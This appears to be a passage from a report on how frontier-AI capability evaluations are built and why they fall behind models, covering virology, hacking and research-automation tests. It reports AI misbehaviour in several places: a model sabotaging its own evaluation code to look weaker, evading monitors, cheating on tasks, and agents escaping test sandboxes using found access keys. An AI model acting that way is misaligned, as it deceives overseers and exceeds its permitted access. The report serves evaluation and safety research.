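Because the survey set a three-month limit, Anthropic could also have checked respondents' forecasts in May by looking at whether modest improvements had turned Opus 4.6 into a replacement for a junior researcher. If respondents had given percentages, Anthropic could have scored each person by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the model had failed, a forecast of 40% would have earned a penalty of 0.16 and a forecast of 1% a penalty of 0.0001. One round would prove little,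 but after several models Anthropic would know whose forecasts to trust.

Having the same experts question an old and a new model, without knowing which was which, could make their sessions more comparable. This would double the work but separate improvement in the model from differences between panels. The review of Mythos 5.1 recommended more experts and an outside assessor with access to all the non-public evidence. It noted that SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

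METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a larger-scale attempt at outside assessment, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside those companies. The report states whether redacted information was important to its conclusions, which helps readers judge how much they are missing.

An outside review is less reassuring if the company can suppress it. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its February report, but it did not use the veto or remove anything. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review for the August report but had not done so.

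Anthropic's later work on the autonomy question was somewhat easier to check, because the engineering test it used for Opus 5.5 had a published threshold, which outsiders could argue was too high.

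## How long a validated test takes to build

Developers turned to surveys and expert panels because the automated tests had become too easy for models and no harder ones were ready. One explanation is that a good test takes longer to build than models take to outgrow it. There is little public evidence for this. SecureBio took about ten months to build its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but METR does not appear to have published how long its task suite took, and the UK institute AISI does not appear to have done so for its cyber ranges. Slow building is also only part of the problem, because models had already outperformed the average virologist before SecureBio recruited many of the people who wrote the VCT.

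### The steps

Test builders start with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what abilities they would need. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio designs each test to measure one ability, such as using biological software, and combines several tests to cover one route to an attack. If a different route becomes more worrying, SecureBio can reuse the tests in a new combination. Without a clear threat model, builders don't know what tasks to write. Anthropic had this problem with state weapons programmes.

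Experts then write the tasks, and other experts check them. Skilled people attempt the tasks to provide an expert baseline. The builders also need a way to score answers, a security review to keep out material too dangerous to circulate, and trial runs to find faults.

These steps often have to be repeated. If a trial run shows that an instruction is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite the task, and the human timings for the old version may no longer apply. Some faults remain after the trial runs, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range and the grader that marked down a reasonable approach by Claude Mythos Preview.

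### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-documented case is the VCT, which SecureBio describes building in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. SecureBio looked for virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and those it recruited had almost six years on average. It found many of them at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting in June 2024.

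Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions. SecureBio also excluded a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous.

SecureBio published the results in April 2025, about ten months after the meeting. That is probably a low estimate of the building time, because SecureBio also recruited by email and must have planned the project before the meeting. SecureBio does not report how many hours its experts spent.

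Building the test faster would not have made it useful for ruling out danger, because Google had released the first model to beat the median virologist on it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024, four months before the meeting. SecureBio had not expected this, and could find out only by giving the questions to both virologists and models. A small pilot in mid-2024 might have shown that the questions were too easy for models, or much harder for virologists than expected.

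### METR's task suite

Most of METR's long tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks. The full set has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that used the 11 families METR has made public. METR has not published how long the set took to write.

METR based the human timings in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* on 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It discarded the rest because the person had failed or broken a rule, for example by using a forbidden AI tool, or because the task was not in the paper's selection. People worked in the same computer environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could check for cheating.

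METR kept correcting the suite after it published the first results in March 2025. By January 2026, it had dropped or revised 40% of the original 170 tasks, removing 15 and changing the description, the human time estimate or both for another 53. It generally did so because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat or the scoring code had errors. The 73 tasks it added also came from HCAST and had passed quality checks only after the first paper. The enlarged suite took ten months to appear even though METR had existing tasks to build on, and it gave reliable figures for the strongest models for little more than three months.

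As METR added more long tasks to its suite, the share with measured human completion times fell. In the original suite, six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, compared with five of the 31 in the new one. METR estimated the rest, which is quicker, but any error in the estimates carries over into the time horizon.

Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the first suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software around them, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

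### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI has built progressively harder hacking tests since 2023, according to its report on Mythos Preview. At first it adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles and commissioned custom ones. Competitors' recorded solving times provide a human baseline for the public puzzles, but the solutions are often online too. To get a baseline for a custom puzzle, AISI has to find people to attempt it.

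Ghanem explained in February 2025 why a range takes much more work to build than a puzzle. A puzzle may need only a few small Linux containers on one flat network, while a realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and monitoring software that would detect an attack. The clues in a range must also fit together. For example, a document on one machine might describe the layout of another part of the network. Software that assembles ranges automatically from stock parts is bad at creating such connections.

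AISI could not simply use existing ranges. Companies had built many to train people, often around a single weakness and with few false trails. Others suited the narrower AI systems of the early 2020s. Few people can build better ranges, and Ghanem said most of those who can are busy defending real networks.

When Ghanem spoke, AISI had some demonstrations working but was still exploring which tools to use. It later credited SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges for its 2026 paper, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The paper came about a year after the talk, but this gap doesn't show how long the ranges took to build, because neither organisation has given a start date, a completion date or the number of people involved.

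### How far ahead a builder has to aim

Suppose the leading model's time horizon is *f* when building starts and doubles every *D* months. After *m* months it will be *f* × 2^(*m*/*D*). If building takes *L* months and the test should then last *T* months, its hardest tasks must still challenge the leading model *L* + *T* months after the start. They must therefore take a person about

*f* × 2^((*L* + *T*)/*D*)

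For example, a test that takes nine months to build and should last a year must allow for 21 months of growth in the horizon. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months, it will double three times, to 96 hours, so the test's hardest tasks must take that long. If it doubles every four months, they must take about 457 hours, or about 11 working weeks.

The nine-month building time is an assumption. The closest documented value is ten months for the VCT, which is a question set and may be a poor guide to how long it takes to build long tasks. The table shows how much the result depends on building time.

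| Building time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 hours | 96 hours |
| 3 months | 53 hours | 161 hours |
| 9 months | 96 hours | 457 hours |
| 10 months (as for the VCT) | 106 hours | 543 hours |

If the doubling time is four months, a test would need 96-hour tasks to last a year, even if it took no time to build. The doubling time is uncertain. METR estimated it at about seven months for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the tasks in the nine-month example would have to take more than 1,700 hours.

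The shorter doubling time, 89 days, fits what happened next. At that rate, models should have gone from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to the 16-hour limit of METR's suite in about four and a half months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that reached the limit, on 7 April 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, models would have reached it in about October.

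The formula holds only if growth stays exponential and task length is a good guide to difficulty. A 457-hour task made up of 400 easy steps might be easier for a model than a ten-hour task that requires one hard idea. The starting horizon should account for models that developers have not yet released. The formula gives a minimum, because testers need some tasks longer than the horizon to measure it well. The formula does not apply to quizzes or to tests that models can pass by cheating.

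Realistic tasks of this length exist. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that an expert needs weeks or months for a full offensive hacking operation. But it is hard to measure how long people take to complete such tasks. Having three people each complete ten 457-hour tasks would take about 13,700 hours of skilled work, or more than six years for one person, even if nobody failed.

Timing people on the tasks can also delay the test so much that the tasks become too short. Suppose the nine months cover everything except timing, and people then work on the finished tasks for 40 hours a week. A 457-hour task would take them 2.6 months. With a four-month doubling time, a test meant to last a year would by then need tasks of about 720 hours. Those would take over four months to time, and the required length would keep growing. With a seven-month doubling time, it would settle at around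 102 hours. Builders can avoid this problem by timing early tasks while they write later ones, by timing parts of a task separately or by estimating the times, as METR did for most of its long tasks.

### Near tests and far tests

The formula treats a test as something people build once, for one date. In practice, testers must split a limited yearly budget between tests for abilities that models are about to reach and tests for more dangerous ones that may be years away. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this choice mathematically.

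Their model places every dangerous ability on a single scale of severity, *y*. An AI system has a true level *y*ₜ, which rises over time. The testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the most severe level that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound on the danger. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity *r*(*y*), which is high where testers have many good tests. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is

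exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*ₜ

The more good tests there are between *x* and the system's true level, the less likely they are to all miss. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the estimate eventually averages about 1/*k* levels below the true level, which is two levels when *k* = 0.5 and half a level when *k* = 2.

In one of the examples, the danger threshold is at level 5 and the scale ends at 10. If the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the chance that testers haven't noticed the crossing by the time the system reaches level 10 is exp(−2.5), or 8%. If they run out of money for harder tests and the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the integral of sensitivity from level 5 to level 10 is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to exp(−0.9), or 41%. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, the chance of missing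 it is above 80%.

These results explain why Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests at a more distant threshold. Testers who build only near the frontier have to guess where it will be next from estimates that are already too low. Their errors accumulate, and a sudden jump in ability can carry a system past all their tests. Testers who build only at a distant threshold get no warning until a system reaches it, so they have no time to prepare a response and may mistake the lack of warnings for safety. If they set the threshold too high, they also miss harms that occur below it.

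Testers who start late have to spend more in less time, and they know less about how fast the danger is growing. Bova and colleagues also simulated what happens when competition between developers steadily reduces spending on new tests. Estimates of the danger improve at first because of earlier investment, then suddenly become much too low. The early improvement could mislead people into thinking they understand the danger well.

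The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they could not work out the sensitivity of real tests. The model's least realistic assumption is that a system never passes a test for a danger it does not pose. Real biology tests have mostly failed because high scores on them do not establish danger. The model also leaves out estimates of what a system cannot do, which developers need to show that it has not reached a threshold.

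The advice to split the budget does not depend on these details, and the record since 2024 supports it. Anthropic had many tests of whether a model could help with known weapons, but few for the next threshold when its models approached it. Tests for a distant threshold look like a waste of money until a model passes the tests for nearer ones, but OpenAI had three new tests ready for its Critical biology threshold before GPT-6 Astra came close to the scores set for them.

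### Building tests with the model under test

AI models could shorten the time it takes to build a test, and developers already use them to work on tests. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could use such access to make itself look less capable. Anthropic also warned that teams on tight schedules "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

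Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it thinks its training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals of its own and it had found no sign of them. The second reason would be partly circular if the tests for such goals relied on software the model had helped repair. The same system card also describes Opus 4.6 as better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

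Honest mistakes are probably the more common danger. A model asked to stop a test from crashing might shorten a time limit or skip a step that caused trouble, and a tired engineer might approve the change. A change that raises the score may lead the developer to apply unnecessary safeguards, while one that lowers it may make a dangerous model appear to be below a threshold.

Testers can check for some of these errors by running models with known scores on the altered test. METR did this when it moved its suite to different software. It ran five models on the same tasks under both systems and found that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old one, though the horizons stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. This check cannot find a fault that affects only a stronger model, such as a grader that rejects a solution no earlier model has tried, so someone also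 has to read the new model's answers.

The case for AI help is strongest in programming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes data suggesting that recent models speed up software developers materially, whereas models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR could not measure the effect reliably, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. These choices probably made the measured speed-up too small.

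Even a large speed-up in programming would shorten only part of the work. Suppose that five of the nine months in the earlier example go to writing and debugging, and four to expert review and human timing. If AI makes writing and debugging three times as fast, the total drops to about 5.7 months. At a four-month doubling time, the hardest tasks would then need to take 256 hours instead of 457. But AI also helps developers build better models. If that shortens the doubling time from four months to 3.4, the required task length goes back up to about where it started.

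Independent checks use up some of the time saved, but they are worth doing because a developer that finishes three months sooner with a wrong score has gained nothing. A second team can limit the delay by reviewing the code while experts are still timing the tasks. Models can reasonably write the environments and scoring scripts if people who did not build the test, or at least a different model, check the changes that can alter a score. METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance, and has begun to study how well models can find ways to tamper with an evaluation.

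Expert checking is the hardest step to hand over to AI. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently gave answers that differed from the VCT's answer key. The key records what a few virologists agreed on, so the models may have been wrong, or the key may contain errors that the reviewers missed. Checking with another model would not settle this, since models trained on much the same literature may share the same mistakes. Cai expects that tests beyond the level of human experts will need new tools. For a question about a failed experiment, the surest way to find the right answer is to repeat the experiment, which could add weeks to the time needed to build the test.

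## Refreshed tests and tests without a top score

Testers who cannot build tests faster have two other ways to keep up with models. They can refresh a test by adding or replacing tasks, generating new ones automatically, or keeping the tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers. They can also use a measure with no maximum, such as how much faster a model makes a program run. Refreshing protects a test from memorization, but leading models passed some private tests the first time they were used. Scores with no maximum kept rising as models improved, but once models passed the cut-off score for a capability threshold, testers could no longer use the score to rule out that the models had reached that threshold.

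### What refreshing can fix

Refreshing helps most against memorization. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the version of ExploitBench that uses recent flaws, which left plenty of room for higher scores. But OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for hacking, and no one had established what a Critical model should score on that version, so the 39% was not a sign of safety.

Automatic generation could supply new tasks much faster than people can write them. It suits hacking tests because a small change to a computer system can produce a new problem. *FrontierCyber*, which describes a benchmark from the testing firm Irregular, gives examples such as installing an application, switching on a service, adding a browser extension or putting the model on the same network as its target. Any of these can open or close a route for an attacker.

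A script could produce 1,000 such variants quickly, but someone would still have to check which ones are solvable. If 300 are not, a perfect attacker would score 70%, and a developer might mistake the failures for a lack of skill in the model. Having experts attempt every variant would bring back most of the delay. Running a strong existing model on them is quicker, but keeping only the variants it solves would discard those that might have challenged the next model.

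Generated tasks also tend to resemble each other. A model that can exploit one badly configured service can probably exploit hundreds of similar ones, so a test can have new answers every month and still suddenly become too easy.

Keeping a test private has the same limit, because models can do well without remembering the answers. Claude Mythos Preview passed the lower mark on Dyno Therapeutics' unpublished design task, and the two Astra models solved AISI's new Zero Energy range.

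### Putting old and new versions on one scale

Refreshing a test makes it harder to compare models. If last year's model got 70% on the old version and this year's gets 55% on the new one, the scores alone don't show which model is better. Builders can link the versions by keeping some tasks in both or running some of the same models on both.

A simple way to do this assumes that a model's chance of success, *p*, depends on its ability, *a*, and the difficulty of the task, *d*:

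ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Under this assumption, a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. (The examples below also treat all the tasks within a set as equally hard.)

Suppose 20 tasks appear in both versions. The old model solved 12 of them (odds of 1.5) and the new model solved 16 (odds of 4), so the new model's odds are 2.67 times as high. The old model scored 70% on the old version, or odds of 2.33, so the new model would have odds of about 6.2 on that version and score about 86%. It scored only 55% on the new version because the tasks were harder.

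This estimate is fragile if the versions share few tasks. With 20 shared tasks, one more or one fewer success by the new model would have moved the estimate to 90% or 82%. If the versions shared only five tasks and the old model solved three of them, the estimate would again be 86% if the new model solved four. If it solved three, the estimate would be 70%, no better than the old model. If it solved all five, its odds would be infinite and the estimate would be 100%.

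Shared tasks are also the oldest in the new version, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If the new model had memorized the answers to four of the 16 shared tasks it solved, and would otherwise have failed them, its true result would be 12, the same as the old model's.

Linking through shared models avoids this problem if the new version has only new tasks. Suppose two older models scored 40% and 60% on the old version and score 20% and 36% on the new one. Both models' odds of success on the new version are 0.375 times their odds on the old one. A new model that scores 60% on the new version has odds of 1.5, which correspond to odds of 4, or a score of 80%, on the old version.

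The conversion holds for the new model only if the factor is the same for strong and weak models, and it can differ. When METR changed its task suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose and that of one GPT-4 version fell, so a conversion based on either model alone would have been badly wrong for the other.

Linking can also show whether a harder version rules anything out. If the old version in the last example had a rule-out mark of 50%, the equivalent mark on the new version would be 27%. The model that scored 60% on the new version has plenty of room to improve, but it is already far above that mark. To use the new version as a rule-out test, the developer would have to raise the mark. They would also need a reason to believe that a dangerous model would reach the higher mark, which writing harder tasks doesn't provide.

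### Irregular's tests on real software

Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, has changed its whole approach, not only its tasks. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* says that a year earlier it was standard to point a model at a vulnerable part of a program and ask it to find and exploit the bug, but that such tests were "no longer sufficient". In December 2025, Irregular introduced CyScenarioBench, which covers full attacks instead of single tasks. According to Axios, it released another benchmark in late June 2026. Axios does not name the benchmark, but the description fits FrontierCyber.

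FrontierCyber uses real software with real configurations. The model has to achieve a security outcome, such as running its own code on a remote machine, gaining higher privileges, reaching a restricted part of a network or reading the messages on a device. Irregular sets each challenge's outcome in advance and keeps it the same for every model. In early runs, models found previously unknown flaws, which no model could have memorized.

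A benchmark of this kind can partly refresh itself, because when a software company fixes a flaw, the next model must find another route. But that makes the challenge different, so Irregular would have to keep a copy of the old software to compare the two models fairly. The copy would become an easier test over time as descriptions of the flaw spread online.

Failures are also hard to interpret. The builders of a staged puzzle know that it has a solution, but a real system with up-to-date software may have none, so a model may fail only because the product is well built. Success is much more informative, so FrontierCyber should be better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one. The test is too new to tell how long it will stay useful. Irregular sells testing, which gives it an interest in describing older tests as inadequate, but the record of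 the older hacking tests supports its view.

### Tests that companies keep private

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of model risks on 1 December 2026. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2026) said it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control, although it also does private work for AI developers. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan publishes every result but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chip-maker NVIDIA, and reports on 78 models.

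The announcement says that the tracker assesses capabilities that could contribute to chemical or biological harm. But the chemical and biological benchmarks shown first on the tracker measure safeguards. Each score is the chance that one attempt to get round a model's restrictions yields help with weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% in chemistry and 2.9% in biology, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. A model with a low score seldom gives such help, but it may still be able to.

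Gray Swan gets new material for these tests from public competitions it runs, in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. When models learn to resist one trick, people invent another, so the test can stay current without scheduled updates. New material for tests of ability is harder to get, because a new virology problem has to come from someone who has worked in a laboratory, while anyone can try a new way of asking a forbidden question.

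A new private test fills part of the gap in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, newly renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and Scale keeps them private because models learn widely distributed tests. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%.

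These scores fall a third short of full marks, a wider gap than on most of the biology quizzes. But FedScoop gives no score for human chemists and no cut-off for concern, so 67% may be far below a worrying level or far above it. Scale also found that models often answered questions they had rated as potentially harmful. This again concerns safeguards more than ability.

The centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has taken a similar approach to testing in general. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform grades models in selected areas on data that only it provides.

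Test questions become harder to keep private the more they are used. A tester who runs a developer's model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, so the questions stay secret only if the developer does not keep them or train on them. Private questions are also harder to correct, because outsiders can't see them and so can't spot ambiguous wording or wrong answers.

### The classified US process

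The US government has gone furthest in keeping tests secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models meet that threshold. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

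There is a good case for keeping the tasks secret. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order overall in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that attackers could use a detailed public benchmark to improve their own systems. The NSA knows more than any company about how states break into well-defended networks, so it may be able to set harder and more realistic tasks.

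The White House said it had met the deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not publish the framework, even though only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked how the government would classify models, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

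At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all AI models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that any company had begun to provide models through it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five days later, Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, that the government had released after the group Protect Democracy sued for them. None of these accounts shows that the government had tested any model under the framework.

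The classified tests may be excellent, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept pace, because they cannot see whether the leading models all pass or all fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This objection is serious because even good builders make mistakes. AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, and Anthropic disclosed that its grader had marked down a sound answer from Mythos Preview. Without those disclosures, readers would not know about either mistake.

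The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres already have government contracts and secure facilities, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. A further review would take up part of the 30-day window, but the centres could review the benchmark itself before any model arrives. The government could also publish when it last replaced the tasks and whether any leading model was still below the threshold, since neither fact would help an attacker much.

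The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. One of these, GLM-5.2, was only about four months behind the best models at hacking. A skill that the government finds in a covered model could therefore soon appear in one that is not covered.

Public testing by the US government shrank over the same period. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

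### Anthropic's speed-up tasks

Tests without a maximum score avoid one problem that refreshing is meant to solve, because no model can get full marks. Anthropic has used several in which a model must make a program run faster. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that takes a tenth of the time scores 10.

In the kernel task, the model speeds up a small routine that does heavy arithmetic on a specialised chip. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard set-up and more than twice that with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of an expert's work, a mark Opus 4.6 passed only with the experimental set-up. Mythos Preview's score is about double Opus 4.6's standard result but not much higher than its experimental one, so elicitation matters just as much when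 a test has no top score.

The other task uses code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026, doubling roughly every three months. A quiz on which both models scored near 100% would not have shown this improvement.

But the higher scores did not help Anthropic rule out a capability threshold. The only mark it had set for the training task was a speed-up of 4, which it considered equal to four to eight hours of work for a skilled person. Opus 4's score of 3 was below that mark, which was some evidence that the model could not do that much work by itself. Anthropic could not make that argument for a model that scored 52, and could not have made it for one that scored 5 either. From then on, the task could show that one model was better than another, but not that either was too weak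 to replace a researcher.

If Anthropic had chosen a higher mark, such as 100, it would have had to explain why a model able to replace a junior researcher would reach it, and why one that reached only 52 could not do the job. Speeding up code is one part of a researcher's work. If it takes up 10% of the time and a model does it instantly, the researcher works 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 times as fast overall, whether the code runs 50 or 500 times faster.

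The engineering test that Anthropic later used for Claude Opus 5.5 had a maximum score of 100%, but it was more useful for ruling out that a model had reached the threshold, because Anthropic had estimated what a model able to replace its researchers would score. That estimate may be wrong, but it connects the score to the threshold, which an unlimited scale cannot do.

A speed-up also has a limit, because a chip can do only so many operations a second and a program has to do some minimum amount of work. If the fastest possible kernel were 500 times as fast as the original, a model that had already made it 399 times as fast could improve by only another 25%. The score depends on the starting program too. If Anthropic had begun with training code that was half as fast, Mythos Preview would have scored about 104 for the same final program.

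Cheating also distorts an open-ended score more than a capped one. On a test with 100 tasks, one false pass adds one point. In a speed-up task, a program that skips most of its work could appear 10,000 times as fast and become the record, so testers must check that the fast program still gives the right output on inputs the model has not seen. Models differ in how often they cheat. On ordinary tasks in Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These rates may not hold for harder tasks, where an honest solution is more difficult to find.

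### Time, cost and unknown flaws

A test that models always pass can still measure how much time and money they need to pass it. RAND first had people attempt a set of hacking puzzles with AI help. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. RAND then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet or Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every puzzle, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person restarted it when a process hung but gave it no useful hacking advice.

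This set was no longer useful as a pass-or-fail test, but a later model could still improve on the results by solving the puzzles in five minutes or for 50 cents. That improvement would matter to an attacker with thousands of targets. AISI used time and cost in the same way to separate the two Astra models on Zero Energy, where neither had failed a complete attempt. David Slater of the attack-testing firm Armadin told Axios that the next benchmarks should measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

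Cost has another advantage over a speed-up, because testers can compare it with something outside the test. If a break-in costs $168 with a model and a criminal group would pay a skilled person $20,000 for the same work, the model has removed an obstacle for that group. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends this kind of comparison. It asks testers to name an attacker, list the money, skills and equipment the attacker already has, and measure how much closer the model brings that attacker to a particular harm. A small gang could gain a great deal from a $168 attack, while a state with its own hackers might gain almost nothing.

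However, money is a poor measure of ability. If a developer halves its prices, the attack costs half as much even though the model is the same. Testers can deal with this by also reporting the time and the number of tokens used. They have to report the budget anyway, because success on AISI's ranges depends on it.

Counting the previously unknown flaws a model finds measures the danger more directly, and finding one can be strong evidence of a dangerous capability, as it was when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

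Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a model finds serious flaws at random times, averaging one a week. In a one-week test, it would have a 37% chance (e^−1) of finding none. Testers would have to run the test for four weeks to bring that chance below 2%, and few developers wait that long before a release.

The counts are also difficult to compare. One flaw that gives control of a phone may matter more than 50 that crash a text editor, so experts have to judge how serious each one is. And once software makers fix the flaws that one model found, an equally good later model would probably find fewer, because the software is safer.

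### Open problems and live opponents

Testers can also set a problem that no one has solved. A model cannot have memorized the answer, and a solution is strong evidence of ability if experts can check it. The screening evasion task in ABC-Bench is close to this kind of problem, since nobody had published a method for it. But failure rules out very little, because a model might be able to do everything a dangerous specialist can do and still fail, as the best human experts have.

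In biology, a model's solution to a test problem could itself be dangerous, for example if it were a new way to make a virus more harmful. Testers can use similar but harmless problems instead. CSIS describes an experiment in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and found 16 that worked, or a little over 5%. A test could score models by the fraction of tested designs that work, which doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

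That experiment used specially trained AI rather than a general-purpose model, and it would be expensive to repeat because it also needed expert researchers, synthetic DNA and a great deal of laboratory work. CSIS concludes that the result is stronger evidence of what AI could do for a well-equipped laboratory than of what it could do for a novice. A similar test would therefore be better suited to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold than to measuring help with known weapons.

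Testers can instead make a hacking test harder by strengthening the defences without changing the network. Some newer ranges include automatic defences and honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal intruders. Adding a security team, which AISI's published ranges have lacked, would answer the objection that models have only beaten unguarded networks.

The score would then depend on the team. Human defenders learn a model's habits after a few attempts, and two teams may differ more than two models do. Testers could rerun an AI defender exactly, and replace it with a stronger one when attackers started to win too often. But if both sides improve at the same rate, attackers that succeed half the time in 2026 will still succeed half the time in 2028, despite being far more capable. That score would help testers judge whether a company with up-to-date defences is safe, but it would badly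 understate the danger to a company still using 2026 defences.

### The danger of realistic tests

The more closely a test resembles the real world, the more harm a model can do while taking it. In several tests in 2026, AI agents got out of the test environment and reached real systems. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July and later resumed them. A halt like this delays outside testing while developers keep training.

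Slater told Axios that models had tried to get out onto the cloud machine hosting the test, using access keys they found there. He said this made it harder to test them even in isolated settings. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly copy classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after these failures testers should not try to make them do so. It wants testers to state what each test leaves out and Congress to pay for secure ranges where outside evaluators can work.

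Isolating a test makes its results less informative. A tester can remove the internet connection and every working access key, and replace real services with imitations. But real attackers look things up, download tools and rent extra machines. A model that fails in a sealed network may have failed only because it lacked a program that any attacker could quickly download.
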